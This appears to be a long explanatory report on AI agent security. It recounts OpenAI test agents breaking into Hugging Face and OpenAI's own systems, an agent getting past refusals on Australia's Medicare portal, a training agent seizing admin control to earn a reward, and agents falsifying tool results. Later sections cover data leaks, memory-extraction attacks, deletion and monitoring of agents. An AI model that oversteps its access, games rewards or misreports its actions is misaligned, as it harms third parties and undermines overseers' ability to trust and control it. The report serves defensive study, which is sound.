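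OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) likewise reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject flags that they had not earned properly. METR's explanation fits better because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept attacking. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

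#### What the agents took and changed

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and created a privileged process in another. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, the company's internal messaging and its private network, along with dozens of keys to other firms' services. They also modified a private code repository, but Hugging Face never released the change.

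The first disclosure, on 16 July, mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Hugging Face was still investigating but had already found that its public models and published software were clean. According to Schneier, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and the only customer records were operational data about searches. The loss to customers was therefore small, although the agents had credentials that could have given them access to much more.

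The agents reached these systems through excess access as well as skill. OpenAI had given many test runs the same shared credential for an internal software store, and the agents used it to exchange messages without having to exploit anything. They also found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens that somebody had left in a public dataset. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials, and that the remedy is still least privilege and credentials that soon expire. That is right but incomplete, because OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route.

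#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of security signals that its monitoring software had sorted using a language model. The agents had got their first secrets from a production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

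OpenAI took longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. This date comes from OpenAI's own report, which is a better source on the company's actions than Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which gives 16 July. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's network. This was the agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert came eight days after they had entered Hugging Face and eleven days after they had reached the internet.

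The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Its records also showed the same outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents were probably the intruder.

The published counts differ because they measure different things. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The daily totals in its later timeline add up to 17,613, according to Dubach's summary on his website. Both figures cover actions that Hugging Face could recover from its side. METR's figure of more than 70,000 covers the messages and files that agents posted for one another across all their projects.

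The start date varies for a similar reason. OpenAI dates the agents' first contact with the internet to 8 July, while the first action that Hugging Face recovered is from 9 July. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach gives it, the agents ran a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's earliest confirmed case is at 11:34. This difference is harder to explain, though the two companies may mean different machines, or OpenAI's records may be incomplete.

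#### The warnings before July

OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open. It tried to attack the internal software store to reach them, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

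On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the probing to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

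OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that point, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

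The delay may also have made the research model worse. Part of its training took place while the agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, not always taking into account how it does so, so a model can learn to overreach if nobody stops it. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that such behaviour increased over a training run that contributed to the model.

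#### Other systems the agents reached

Hugging Face's production servers were not the only systems that the agents entered or used. OpenAI's report describes several more.

| System and date | What the agents accessed or changed | Who noticed, and from what | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face user accounts, 26 May | Used exposed tokens to create a repository and web applications | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access at about that time | OpenAI gives no date for finding the changes |
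| A user's account at an unnamed storage service, 9–13 July | Stored stolen credentials and attack files there | OpenAI's responders, from a file that led them to the account | About 11 days |
| A customer's application on the cloud service Modal, from 9 July | Took full control of the application's container and attacked other systems from it | OpenAI, during its investigation | OpenAI gives no date |
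| OpenAI's own cloud systems, 19 July | Read 956 stored secrets and took control of a group of servers | OpenAI's monitoring tool, from unusual account activity | Same day |

Even in the last case, an early alert did not prevent the damage. The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37.

### The Medicare statistics portal

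On 18 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in Australia. It visited a portal that publishes aggregated statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's first requests were routine, but the portal then refused it certain information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and found a way around the blocks.

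This is a clear case of overreach. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, and its task was one an office worker might give an assistant. OpenAI said the incident arose during an internal evaluation in which its models were answering questions about Australia, and that the models "took actions we did not intend".

The agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI describes the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and says it found no evidence of access to patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that, according to Australian authorities, the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's description does not mention. If so, the agent changed the system and had more access than it needed, since its task only required reading figures.

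Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said nobody had compromised the main Medicare system. Early reports also mentioned the websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles later said the agent's visits to those sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information.

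The Australian government did not notice the incident. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing its agents' past activity, a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre on 15 September. Albanese made his announcement in New York on Wednesday 23 September. Some accounts give the Australian date, Thursday the 24th.

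The earliest warning sign came when the portal refused requests that it should not grant, but nobody in the government followed up on the refusals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. He also criticised OpenAI for the delay. Emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that there were delays in Canberra as well. The portal was an old system, and the minister for government services has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one.

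Asianet Newsable repeats the description of this as the first known case of an AI system breaching a government network. That is true only if we exclude cases of people misusing AI, because Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that GTG-1002 used Claude to gain access to government agencies, with people choosing the targets.

### Incidents that nobody has reported

The June Medicare breach could easily have gone undiscovered. It came to light because the agents that breached Hugging Face in July were conspicuous enough for the company to notice. OpenAI traced them, and the embarrassment led it to search its old records.

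OpenAI could make that search because it had kept detailed records of its agents' runs, and it reviewed millions of them in its wider investigation. A company that keeps only its agents' final messages could not search this way. If an attacker ran a freely available model on private computers, the model's provider would have no records to search. Hugging Face considered this possibility in July, before it knew where the agents came from. Known incidents therefore come disproportionately from a few large AI companies, and from agents that were conspicuous or whose owners later reviewed their records. We cannot calculate a rate from these incidents, because we don't know how many went undetected or in how many runs an agent had the opportunity to do harm.

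Test conditions make it even harder to generalise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. However, OpenAI measured this on its own product, and METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards work. The Medicare agent was also part of an internal evaluation, so neither case shows how often a customer's agent would do the same.

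METR's inquiry had other limits. It covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR also gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

The records may also be wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the result of a tool call. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded results that were already false. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

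## Where can sensitive data leak between collection and deletion?

An agent can leak data while doing routine work correctly, even when nobody is attacking it. The invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but also pass that supplier's bank details to a tool that doesn't need them. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the definition. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark from Polytechnique Montréal, distinguishes three levels. The first is a policy violation, in which an agent shares more data than the task requires, even if only with another part of the same system. The second is amplified risk, because someone could steal each extra copy or keep it too long. The third is an actual breach, in which the data reaches a person or company with no right to it. AgentLeak measures policy violations, so its percentages are weak evidence of how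 often an outsider learned anything.

### Six kinds of disclosure

Lahjouji and Colaco classify leaks by what they reveal, whatever caused them. Their survey lists six "disclosure outcomes".

| Outcome | What happens | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | The agent's answer gives sensitive data to someone not entitled to it | A supplier asks about a payment, and the reply contains another supplier's account number |
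| Intermediate steps | Sensitive data appears in a query, a retrieved row, a tool argument or the model's reasoning | The final message says only "paid", but the bank details are in the log |
| Schema and metadata | The structure around the data reveals something | An error message mentions a column called "suspected_fraud" |
| Inference | One response lets the reader deduce something it does not state | A printing firm reads that it is the cheaper of the company's two printers, and so learns that its rival charges more |
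| Composition | Several permitted responses together reveal what none of them reveals alone | Two agents each answer a harmless question about spending |
| Breach of policy or consent | Accurate data goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose | The agent gives suppliers' contact addresses to the marketing department |

Even in an agent's direct output, it can be unclear what counts as a leak. If a supplier asks what a company has noted about the supplier's late deliveries and the agent replies that it cannot share that note, the supplier learns that the note exists. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of leaks from the memory of commercial agents, therefore gives a separate label to replies that confirm the agent has stored a fact but do not disclose the fact itself.

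Leaks through inference are harder to test for, because the sensitive fact does not appear in the text. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for them with two models. An agent drafts a reply for a user, with the user's stored memories in its context. A second model sees only the reply and has up to three guesses about the sender. Each guess must name the underlying attribute, so "asks for a lower-sodium meal" does not count, but a medical condition that would explain the request presumably does.

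Agents also seem to treat some kinds of data as more private than others. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents protected passwords and legal identifiers better than travel bookings, personal preferences and messages. This is a problem for any rule about purpose or consent, because an ordinary email can contain something its author would not want passed on.

#### Two harmless answers

Suppose the company's staff may ask the invoice agent about total spending, and a separate purchasing agent about suppliers. A company rule forbids both agents from telling staff what any individual supplier earns. In April an employee asks the invoice agent how much the company spent on translation in March, and it answers €6,200. The employee then asks the purchasing agent who translated for the company that month, and the only translator was a freelancer named Keller.

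Each answer follows the rule, but together they disclose Keller's fee. To prevent this, the purchasing agent would need access to the answers the invoice agent had already given the same employee. A filter that checks one answer at a time doesn't have that information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies the same problem in groups of agents, where an adversary collects harmless pieces of information from several agents.

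Lahjouji and Colaco call a leak inference if it involves one response and composition if it involves two or more. They don't keep to this strictly, because they also count as inference statistics from a single database that together expose someone. If the employee had asked the invoice agent for the translation total with and without Keller, either label would fit. With either label, a control has to consider more than one answer, which is why the survey calls composition the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

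### From the query to the payment

Data can leak during collection before the database returns anything. The query contains a supplier number, so anyone who can read the database's query log can see which firms are sending invoices. If the model writes a query for disputed invoices only, the log also shows that the company is in a dispute. An attacker can also learn the database's structure. Lahjouji and Colaco cite attacks that accurately reconstructed hidden table and column names by questioning a model that writes database queries.

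The returned rows are a bigger risk, because an agent often reads more than it needs. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described a case from the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token (a kind of password for software) for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

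In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

This required no attack, because the file had no access rules for individual lines and the agent loop sends the whole context to the model's provider. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika blames the repetition on agents not retaining rules between sessions. That is plausible, but the project's instructions pointed to the same file every time, so the assistant would probably have opened it again even if it had retained them.

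The account comes from a vendor that found the case with its own monitoring product, NordLayer AI Scout, and has an interest in showing that companies need such products. TechRadar does not name the company or the AI service. It also does not report that anyone misused the passwords, so the case is evidence that they were exposed but not that they were stolen.

During processing, the model may repeat sensitive data in its reasoning even if it never uses that data in an action, so logs that include the reasoning are sensitive too. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models on 100 scenarios each. Data the task did not require appeared more often in the logs, which included the models' reasoning, than in tool arguments. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 85% in logs and 74% in tool arguments.

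An agent sends data out in the arguments of its tool calls. Across the five models, these arguments included unnecessary sensitive data in between 62% and 86% of scenarios. A free-text field makes this easy. If create_payment accepts a reference line, the model might write "paid early because of illness", and the bank would then process health information it didn't need.

### What agents send each other

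Sharing begins when the invoice agent sends a confirmation, but a larger leak can happen earlier if it delegates work. Suppose it uses a sub-agent to check tax numbers. The sub-agent needs only a name and a number, but the invoice agent could forward the supplier's complete row, since that takes no effort and includes everything the sub-agent might request.

AgentLeak measures how often this happens. It has 1,000 invented scenarios, with 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields, usually about 29, and an allowed set of about three that the task really requires. Two experts in the field concerned chose the allowed set. With V as the vault and A as the allowed set, a channel C leaks when

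there is a field v in V but not in A with sim(v, C) > 0.72

Here sim scores how closely the channel's content matches the field, so the test can catch paraphrases as well as exact copies. The software first looks for planted markers, then for patterns such as card numbers, and finally has a language model judge the meaning. In the breakdown by type, 184 of 226 leaks were paraphrases, which a filter that searches for known formats would miss. An example is a statement that a patient was being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnostic code.

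El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker. After they excluded failed runs, 4,979 pairs remained. The table shows how often the two-agent version leaked.

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents | Clean output but internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
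| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The agents' shared memory leaked in 46.7% of runs, and 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked somewhere. The single agent leaked in its final output in 43.2% of runs, more often than the pair did, so a company that checked only final outputs would conclude that adding a second agent had improved privacy. The pair's lower rate of leaks in final outputs may not come from the division of labour, since El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that the coordinator also got a more structured prompt.

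Checking only outputs misses about 60% of the runs that leaked data. The paper understates this result by reporting it as 41.7% of violations, when 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing. In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on the final output reduced leaks there from 48% to 1%, but leaks in the internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter did not check those channels.

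Half of the scenarios included an attack, but this hardly affected how often data leaked. Messages between agents leaked sensitive data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one. Evidently, most of the leakage happened because models ordinarily passed on whatever data they had.

The exact leak rate is less certain. In a separate test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked data in messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but that cannot be right if the main test's 69.3% rate was also measured without attacks. The choice of scenarios may explain the difference. The models also date from 2024, every team had only two agents, and all the scenarios were in English. For every model and in all four fields, agents leaked more in messages to each other than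 in answers to people, and that pattern should carry over to newer systems.

### How memory carries data from one user to another

Storage creates a further risk, because an agent that serves many people may keep what they all tell it in one place. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could extract other users' data from two existing agents, both running on GPT-4o. One helps clinicians search health records and the other shops online. Each had a memory of 200 earlier user queries with the agent's solutions. For every new query, the agent retrieves the three or four most similar earlier queries, with their solutions, and puts them in its context as examples.

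With 30 prompts, an attacker who could only type queries, like any other user, recovered 50 of the 200 stored queries from a health agent and 26 from a shopping agent. The health agent's queries could contain a patient's condition.

The 30 prompts caused the health agent to retrieve 55 different records, and the attacker obtained 50 of them. The shopping agent retrieved 27, of which the attacker obtained 26. The models therefore leaked nearly every record that entered the context. The rest of the records in memory stayed private only because no prompt retrieved them. The attacker generally obtained more records with more prompts, a larger memory or more examples per query.

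Both agents kept all users' records together, and the paper acknowledges that separating them would limit the attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests with synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked this kind of leak: dividing the store by user, filtering records by owner, or checking ownership before the model saw the results. The 2025 figures are best read as a warning about shared memory without such a check.

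#### Six phases of a memory

Most of the survey's authors work at MemTensor, a Shanghai developer of AI memory systems. The survey divides the life of a memory into six phases. Suppose that in March the freelancer Keller emails the company to ask for early payment because she is ill.

1. **Write.** The agent saves a note that Keller was ill and wanted her money within seven days. The main security question is who can cause such an entry, since a planted email could produce a false one.
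2. **Store.** The memory software indexes the note and merges it with others into a summary of the month. It may also discard old entries, though a rule that keeps whatever the agent uses most could preserve the most sensitive ones.
3. **Retrieve.** Keller's April invoice arrives, and the runtime puts the note in the context.
4. **Execute.** The note affects what the agent does. It might pay early again, or wish Keller a good recovery in an email that her business partner also reads.
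5. **Share and propagate.** The invoice agent passes the summary to the purchasing agent, which saves it in its own memory.
6. **Forget and rollback.** Keller asks the company to delete what it knows about her illness, or an engineer restores the memory to an earlier state after a fault.

In March, the agent had a legitimate reason to know about the illness. It leaked the information in April, in a different session, from a copy in someone else's summary. Using stored data can also add to it. Lin and colleagues cite simulations in which agents repeated or presupposed personal details and users' replies confirmed them for the stored profile. Keller, for example, might answer the good wishes by naming her illness.

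### What survives deletion

Keller's request is hard to fulfil because the company's systems have already made other records from the original note about her illness, and deleting the note does not delete them.

The monthly summary is a new text with its own identifier, so deleting the note by its identifier doesn't change the summary. It might still say that two freelancers wanted early payment, one of them because of illness. To remove the note's information, the software would need a record that the summary drew on the note, and someone would have to rewrite the summary without losing the other freelancer's request.

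The embeddings, the lists of numbers the agent uses to find relevant text, are also separate objects. The software computed one from the note and another from the summary. If the software deletes the note's text but leaves the note's embedding in the index, an attacker may still be able to reconstruct part of the text. The summary's embedding also still works, so a question about Keller can bring up her illness.

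The purchasing agent has its own copy of the note, which the invoice agent cannot delete unless someone has built a way to pass on deletion requests. If another company operates the purchasing agent, Keller's client may have to trust that company's assurance that the copy was deleted. A run already under way may also have the note in its context or in an unfinished plan.

The agent may also have drawn a general lesson from Keller's case, such as to pay freelancers within seven days when they report an illness. The lesson doesn't name her, but if it came from her case alone, someone who knew that might still work out what had happened. Whether to delete the lesson along with the note is a matter of company policy.

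Even after a successful deletion, the information can come back in two other ways. Keller's original email is still in the mailbox, so the agent might read it again and write a new note. An engineer who restores an old snapshot of the memory would also bring back the deleted note, unless the software reapplies the deletions made since.

#### How to test whether a memory is gone

If the agent can't answer a question about Keller, that is weak evidence that the data is gone, because the usual search may have missed a summary that still exists. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark, MemCut, that tests for this by also giving the surviving records directly to a model and asking what it can recover. Another benchmark, AfterDeleteBench, compares a system that received and then deleted a piece of information with one that never had it, and checks whether the information returns to memory or reappears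 in a later session.

Lin and colleagues propose a standard they call verified forgetting. Let M be the memory, including summaries, indexes, logs and controlled copies, and F(M) the memory after the deletion. Testers draw questions q from a fixed set, and Expose equals 1 if an answer reveals the deleted content. The deletion passes when

Pr[Expose(q, F(M)) = 1] ≤ ε

The probability that a test question recovers the information must be no higher than a limit, ε, that the testers set in advance. The testers must also show that the system held the information before the deletion, because otherwise a system that had never stored it would pass. The guarantee covers only the stores and kinds of question they include. If they leave out the purchasing agent, the invoice agent could pass even though it could still learn of Keller's illness by sending the purchasing agent one message.

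#### The cost of deleting everything

In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco wrote that none of the controls they surveyed could delete data already written to an agent's memory or index. By November, Lin and colleagues had described LinEra, a system that does this for derived memories. LinEra records every source visible to the model when it wrote a memory. If someone deletes a source, LinEra uses cryptography to make everything derived from it unreadable, even to a thief who later obtains the store and its current keys.

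This solves the problem of the forgotten summary but can also destroy a lot of other information. In LinEra's own tests on ten long conversations, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the memories. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, because every summary depended on every turn in its session. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%.

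As a result, the agent answered questions about the conversations less accurately. Its F1 score, which measures how well answers match the correct ones, dropped from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with shorter summaries. These scores are from before the system rebuilt any memories from the remaining sources, so some of the loss may be temporary.

Ten conversations and one small model are weak evidence for exact figures, but the reason for the difference applies generally. If the invoice agent writes one summary a month, Keller's deletion request could erase what it learned in March about every supplier. If it writes separate notes for each supplier, the company loses little more than the notes about her. Neither design removes the email mentioning her illness from her business partner's inbox.

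## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

Rerunning an agent on the same input is an unreliable way to find out why it misbehaved, though this often works for conventional programs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's choices are partly random and its context varies. An investigator therefore needs a trace, the ordered record of one agent run, including its model calls, tool calls and results. The software must write the trace during the run, since nobody can produce it afterwards.

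### The record of one tool call

In the attacked run at the hypothetical company, the agent's third tool call mailed the supplier table to an outsider. A useful record of that call would look like this:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:09 UTC |
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, with the certificate it presented |
| Person it acts for | Head of accounts, under a standing order to pay incoming invoices |
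| Delegation chain | Head of accounts → invoice agent, valid until 31 December |
| Model version | The model requested and the exact version that answered |
| Tool version | send_mail 2.3, with the description the model received |
| Arguments | Recipient: an outside address. Message: 4,000 supplier rows |
| Source of each argument | Recipient: copied from the result of call 1 (read_mail). Message: copied from the result of call 2 (query_suppliers) |
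| Authorisation decision | Allowed at 09:14:07, under a rule that lets the agent write to any address |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message and returned an identifier |
| Change made | One message left the company, and one copy is in the sent-mail folder |

The sources field shows how the attack worked. In a normal run, the address for the confirmation comes from the supplier's row, but here it came from a stranger's email. Without that field, the record would show only that the agent wrote to an address it had never used before, which also happens whenever the company takes on a new supplier.

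Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give a precise format for this part of the record. They write a trace as (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where u is the user's request and each c is a tool call. Every argument has a name, a value, a set of sources and a derivation type. The sources of an argument in call i can only be the request or earlier calls:

s ⊆ {u, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁}

The derivation type is "verbatim" if the model copied the value, "derived" if it worked the value out from the sources, and "generated" if it made the value up. Both arguments in the table are verbatim. A payment amount the agent converted from dollars would be derived.

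To collect this information, Sequeira and colleagues add instructions to the agent's prompt and extra fields to each tool's arguments. The model fills in the fields, and their software removes them before the tool runs. The tools need no changes, but the model supplies this data about itself, and the researchers describe the data as "not fully trusted". The company can check a claim of verbatim copying by searching for the address in the stored result of call 1, but it has no such simple test for a derived value.

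The authorisation field should record the rule applied and the time of the decision, as well as the word "allowed". The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. After an attacker takes over one component, the agent keeps relying on the old decisions to reach account functions that should need a new check each time. A log that recorded only "allowed" would not show that the decision was out of date.

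The result and the change are separate fields because the result is what the tool returned to the agent, while the change is what happened in the other system. The best evidence of the change is that system's own log. If a payment system accepts an order and cancels it an hour later, the agent's trace still shows a successful payment.

The tool's name is not enough to identify it either. PromptArmor's survey of connectors found that suppliers often rewrite a tool's description and add functions without changing its name. The description an investigator reads today may therefore differ from the one that influenced the model when it acted.

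### Which agent acted, and for whom

Suppose the invoice agent and the purchasing agent both log in to the supplier database as "finance-service". The database's log shows that finance-service read 4,000 rows at 09:14. To find out which agent read them, someone has to compare the time with both agents' traces, and may not be able to tell if one trace is missing. Shared credentials also make theft harder to notice, since an intruder's activity is mixed with that of several legitimate users.

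The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Under its guidance, the company keeps a registry of these identities, refuses any key not on it, and regularly compares it with the agents actually running. In every call between an agent and a service, both sides prove who they are. The guidance also recommends logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges, because a record of today's permissions does not show what the agent was allowed to do last month.

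The person an agent acts for is less obvious when nobody typed a request. An email starts the invoice run, but the agent does not work for the sender, so the record should name whoever approved the standing order. If the agent then hands work to a sub-agent that checks tax numbers, the record should show the chain head of accounts → invoice agent → tax agent, the permissions passed on at each step, and the date they expire. The guidance calls for such "recorded grant chains" and for a ban on delegation without an expiry date.

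A separate identity does not show whether an action was legitimate. In the attacked run, the invoice agent presented its own valid certificate when it sent the table away. The guidance gives a procurement example of the same problem, in which the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action, which delays detection.

### Traces and spans

Most software for recording agent runs borrows its structure from web service monitoring. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for these records, builds a trace from spans. A span describes one unit of work, with a name, a start and end time, the identifier of its parent span (the first span has none), and a list of attributes. When one program calls another, it passes along the identifiers of the trace and the current span, so software can later assemble spans from different machines into one tree.

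OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows that an agent's top span is called invoke_agent, and that below it are a chat span for each model call and an execute_tool span for each tool call. A normal invoice run therefore produces ten spans (one for the run, five for model calls and four for tool calls), while the attacked run produces twelve.

The monitoring company Honeycomb gives two rules for recording a hand-off between agents. Each agent must have its own name, and the calling agent must record the invoke_agent span while the called agent records its own work. If a developer leaves out the name, Honeycomb displays the agent's work under "Unknown".

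#### The state of the standard

OpenTelemetry calls its lists of agreed names "semantic conventions". Those for generative AI are in use but unfinished. OpenTelemetry announces in *Moved* that they now have their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the move happened in June 2026 and that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, but he gives the cautious advice to adopt the conventions and keep track of the version. The conventions now also cover calls through the Model Context Protocol, so a tool server's spans can join the agent's trace if both sides support this.

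The version matters because field names can still change. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells existing recording software to keep its old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. Two agents in the same company could therefore record the same thing under different names, and a search for only one name would miss the other agent's records.

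The April conventions cover some of the fields in the table above, including the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested and the model that answered, and the data source. According to the conventions, the name of the model's provider is only the recording software's best guess, because many providers accept requests in the same format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds the tool's name, description, arguments and result. Neither list of span fields includes the person the agent acts for, the delegation chain, the authorisation decision, the source of each argument or the change made, so a company has to add these itself.

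By default, the software records even less, only details such as model names, durations and token counts (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Recording prompts, tool arguments and tool results is optional because they may contain sensitive data. With the default settings, the trace of the attacked invoice would show two mail calls instead of the usual one and a jump in the amount of text the model received, but not the recipient or the supplier rows.

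This default is sensible for measuring speed and cost but poor for security. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that detectors did much better with the content of tool calls than with metadata alone. The next section covers how well such detectors work.

OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems store prompts, arguments and results separately and put only references to them in the spans. An engineer looking for a slow tool can then read the trace without access to anyone's bank details, while an investigator with permission can open the stored content.

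### Where to observe the agent

An operator can record the same run from several places, and each gives a different view.

| Observation point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (the code library on which a developer builds the agent) | The context, the model's output and the tool calls it chose | What a tool does internally, and what other programs do after the agent starts them |
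| Gateway between agent and tools | The name, arguments and response of every call that passes through it | The model's reasoning, and any action that takes another route |
| Operating system of the agent's machine | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The purpose of these events, and anything that happens on another machine |
| Target service, such as the supplier database | The requests it received and the changes to its own data | What the agent read elsewhere, and whom it acted for unless the request includes this |

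For the invoice agent, the gateway is probably the best single place to record, because all four tools are outside services and the agent doesn't need to run other programs. But a coding agent may run a script that opens files and connects to the internet, while the framework and the gateway record only one call to run the script.

Neither the framework nor the gateway would reveal that a tool did something other than what it reported. If someone had altered the code behind send_mail to copy each message to a second address, both would record a normal call with a normal result. Only a record from the machine that runs the tool, or from its network, would show the extra message. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside what the agent's owner monitors, which is common when another company runs them.

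#### Checking the agent's own report

An agent's summary of its actions is short and readable but unreliable as a record. The same model produces both the actions and the summary, so any error or planted instruction that affected the actions can also affect the summary. Agents also misreport without being attacked. Claude did so in the 2025 espionage campaign, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool results.

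The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. At the invoice company, this could be a daily comparison of two counts, which works only because they come from different systems. On a day with 200 paid invoices, the agent should report 200 confirmations and the mail server should have sent 200 messages on the agent's behalf. If the server sent 201, someone should look at the extra message.

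It also works only if the agent cannot change the server's log. In another of the guidance's hypothetical cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has permission to write almost anywhere. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

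#### A system that joins two levels

A record from the operating system shows what happened but gives little sense of why. To such a monitor, an agent writing a script to analyse data looks the same as one writing malicious code, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out. Their system, AgentSight, combines the operating system's view with the agent's conversation with its model. It uses eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel of an operating system, and it works as follows:

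1. One program reads the messages between the agent and the model, at the point where the agent's encryption software handles them as plain text.
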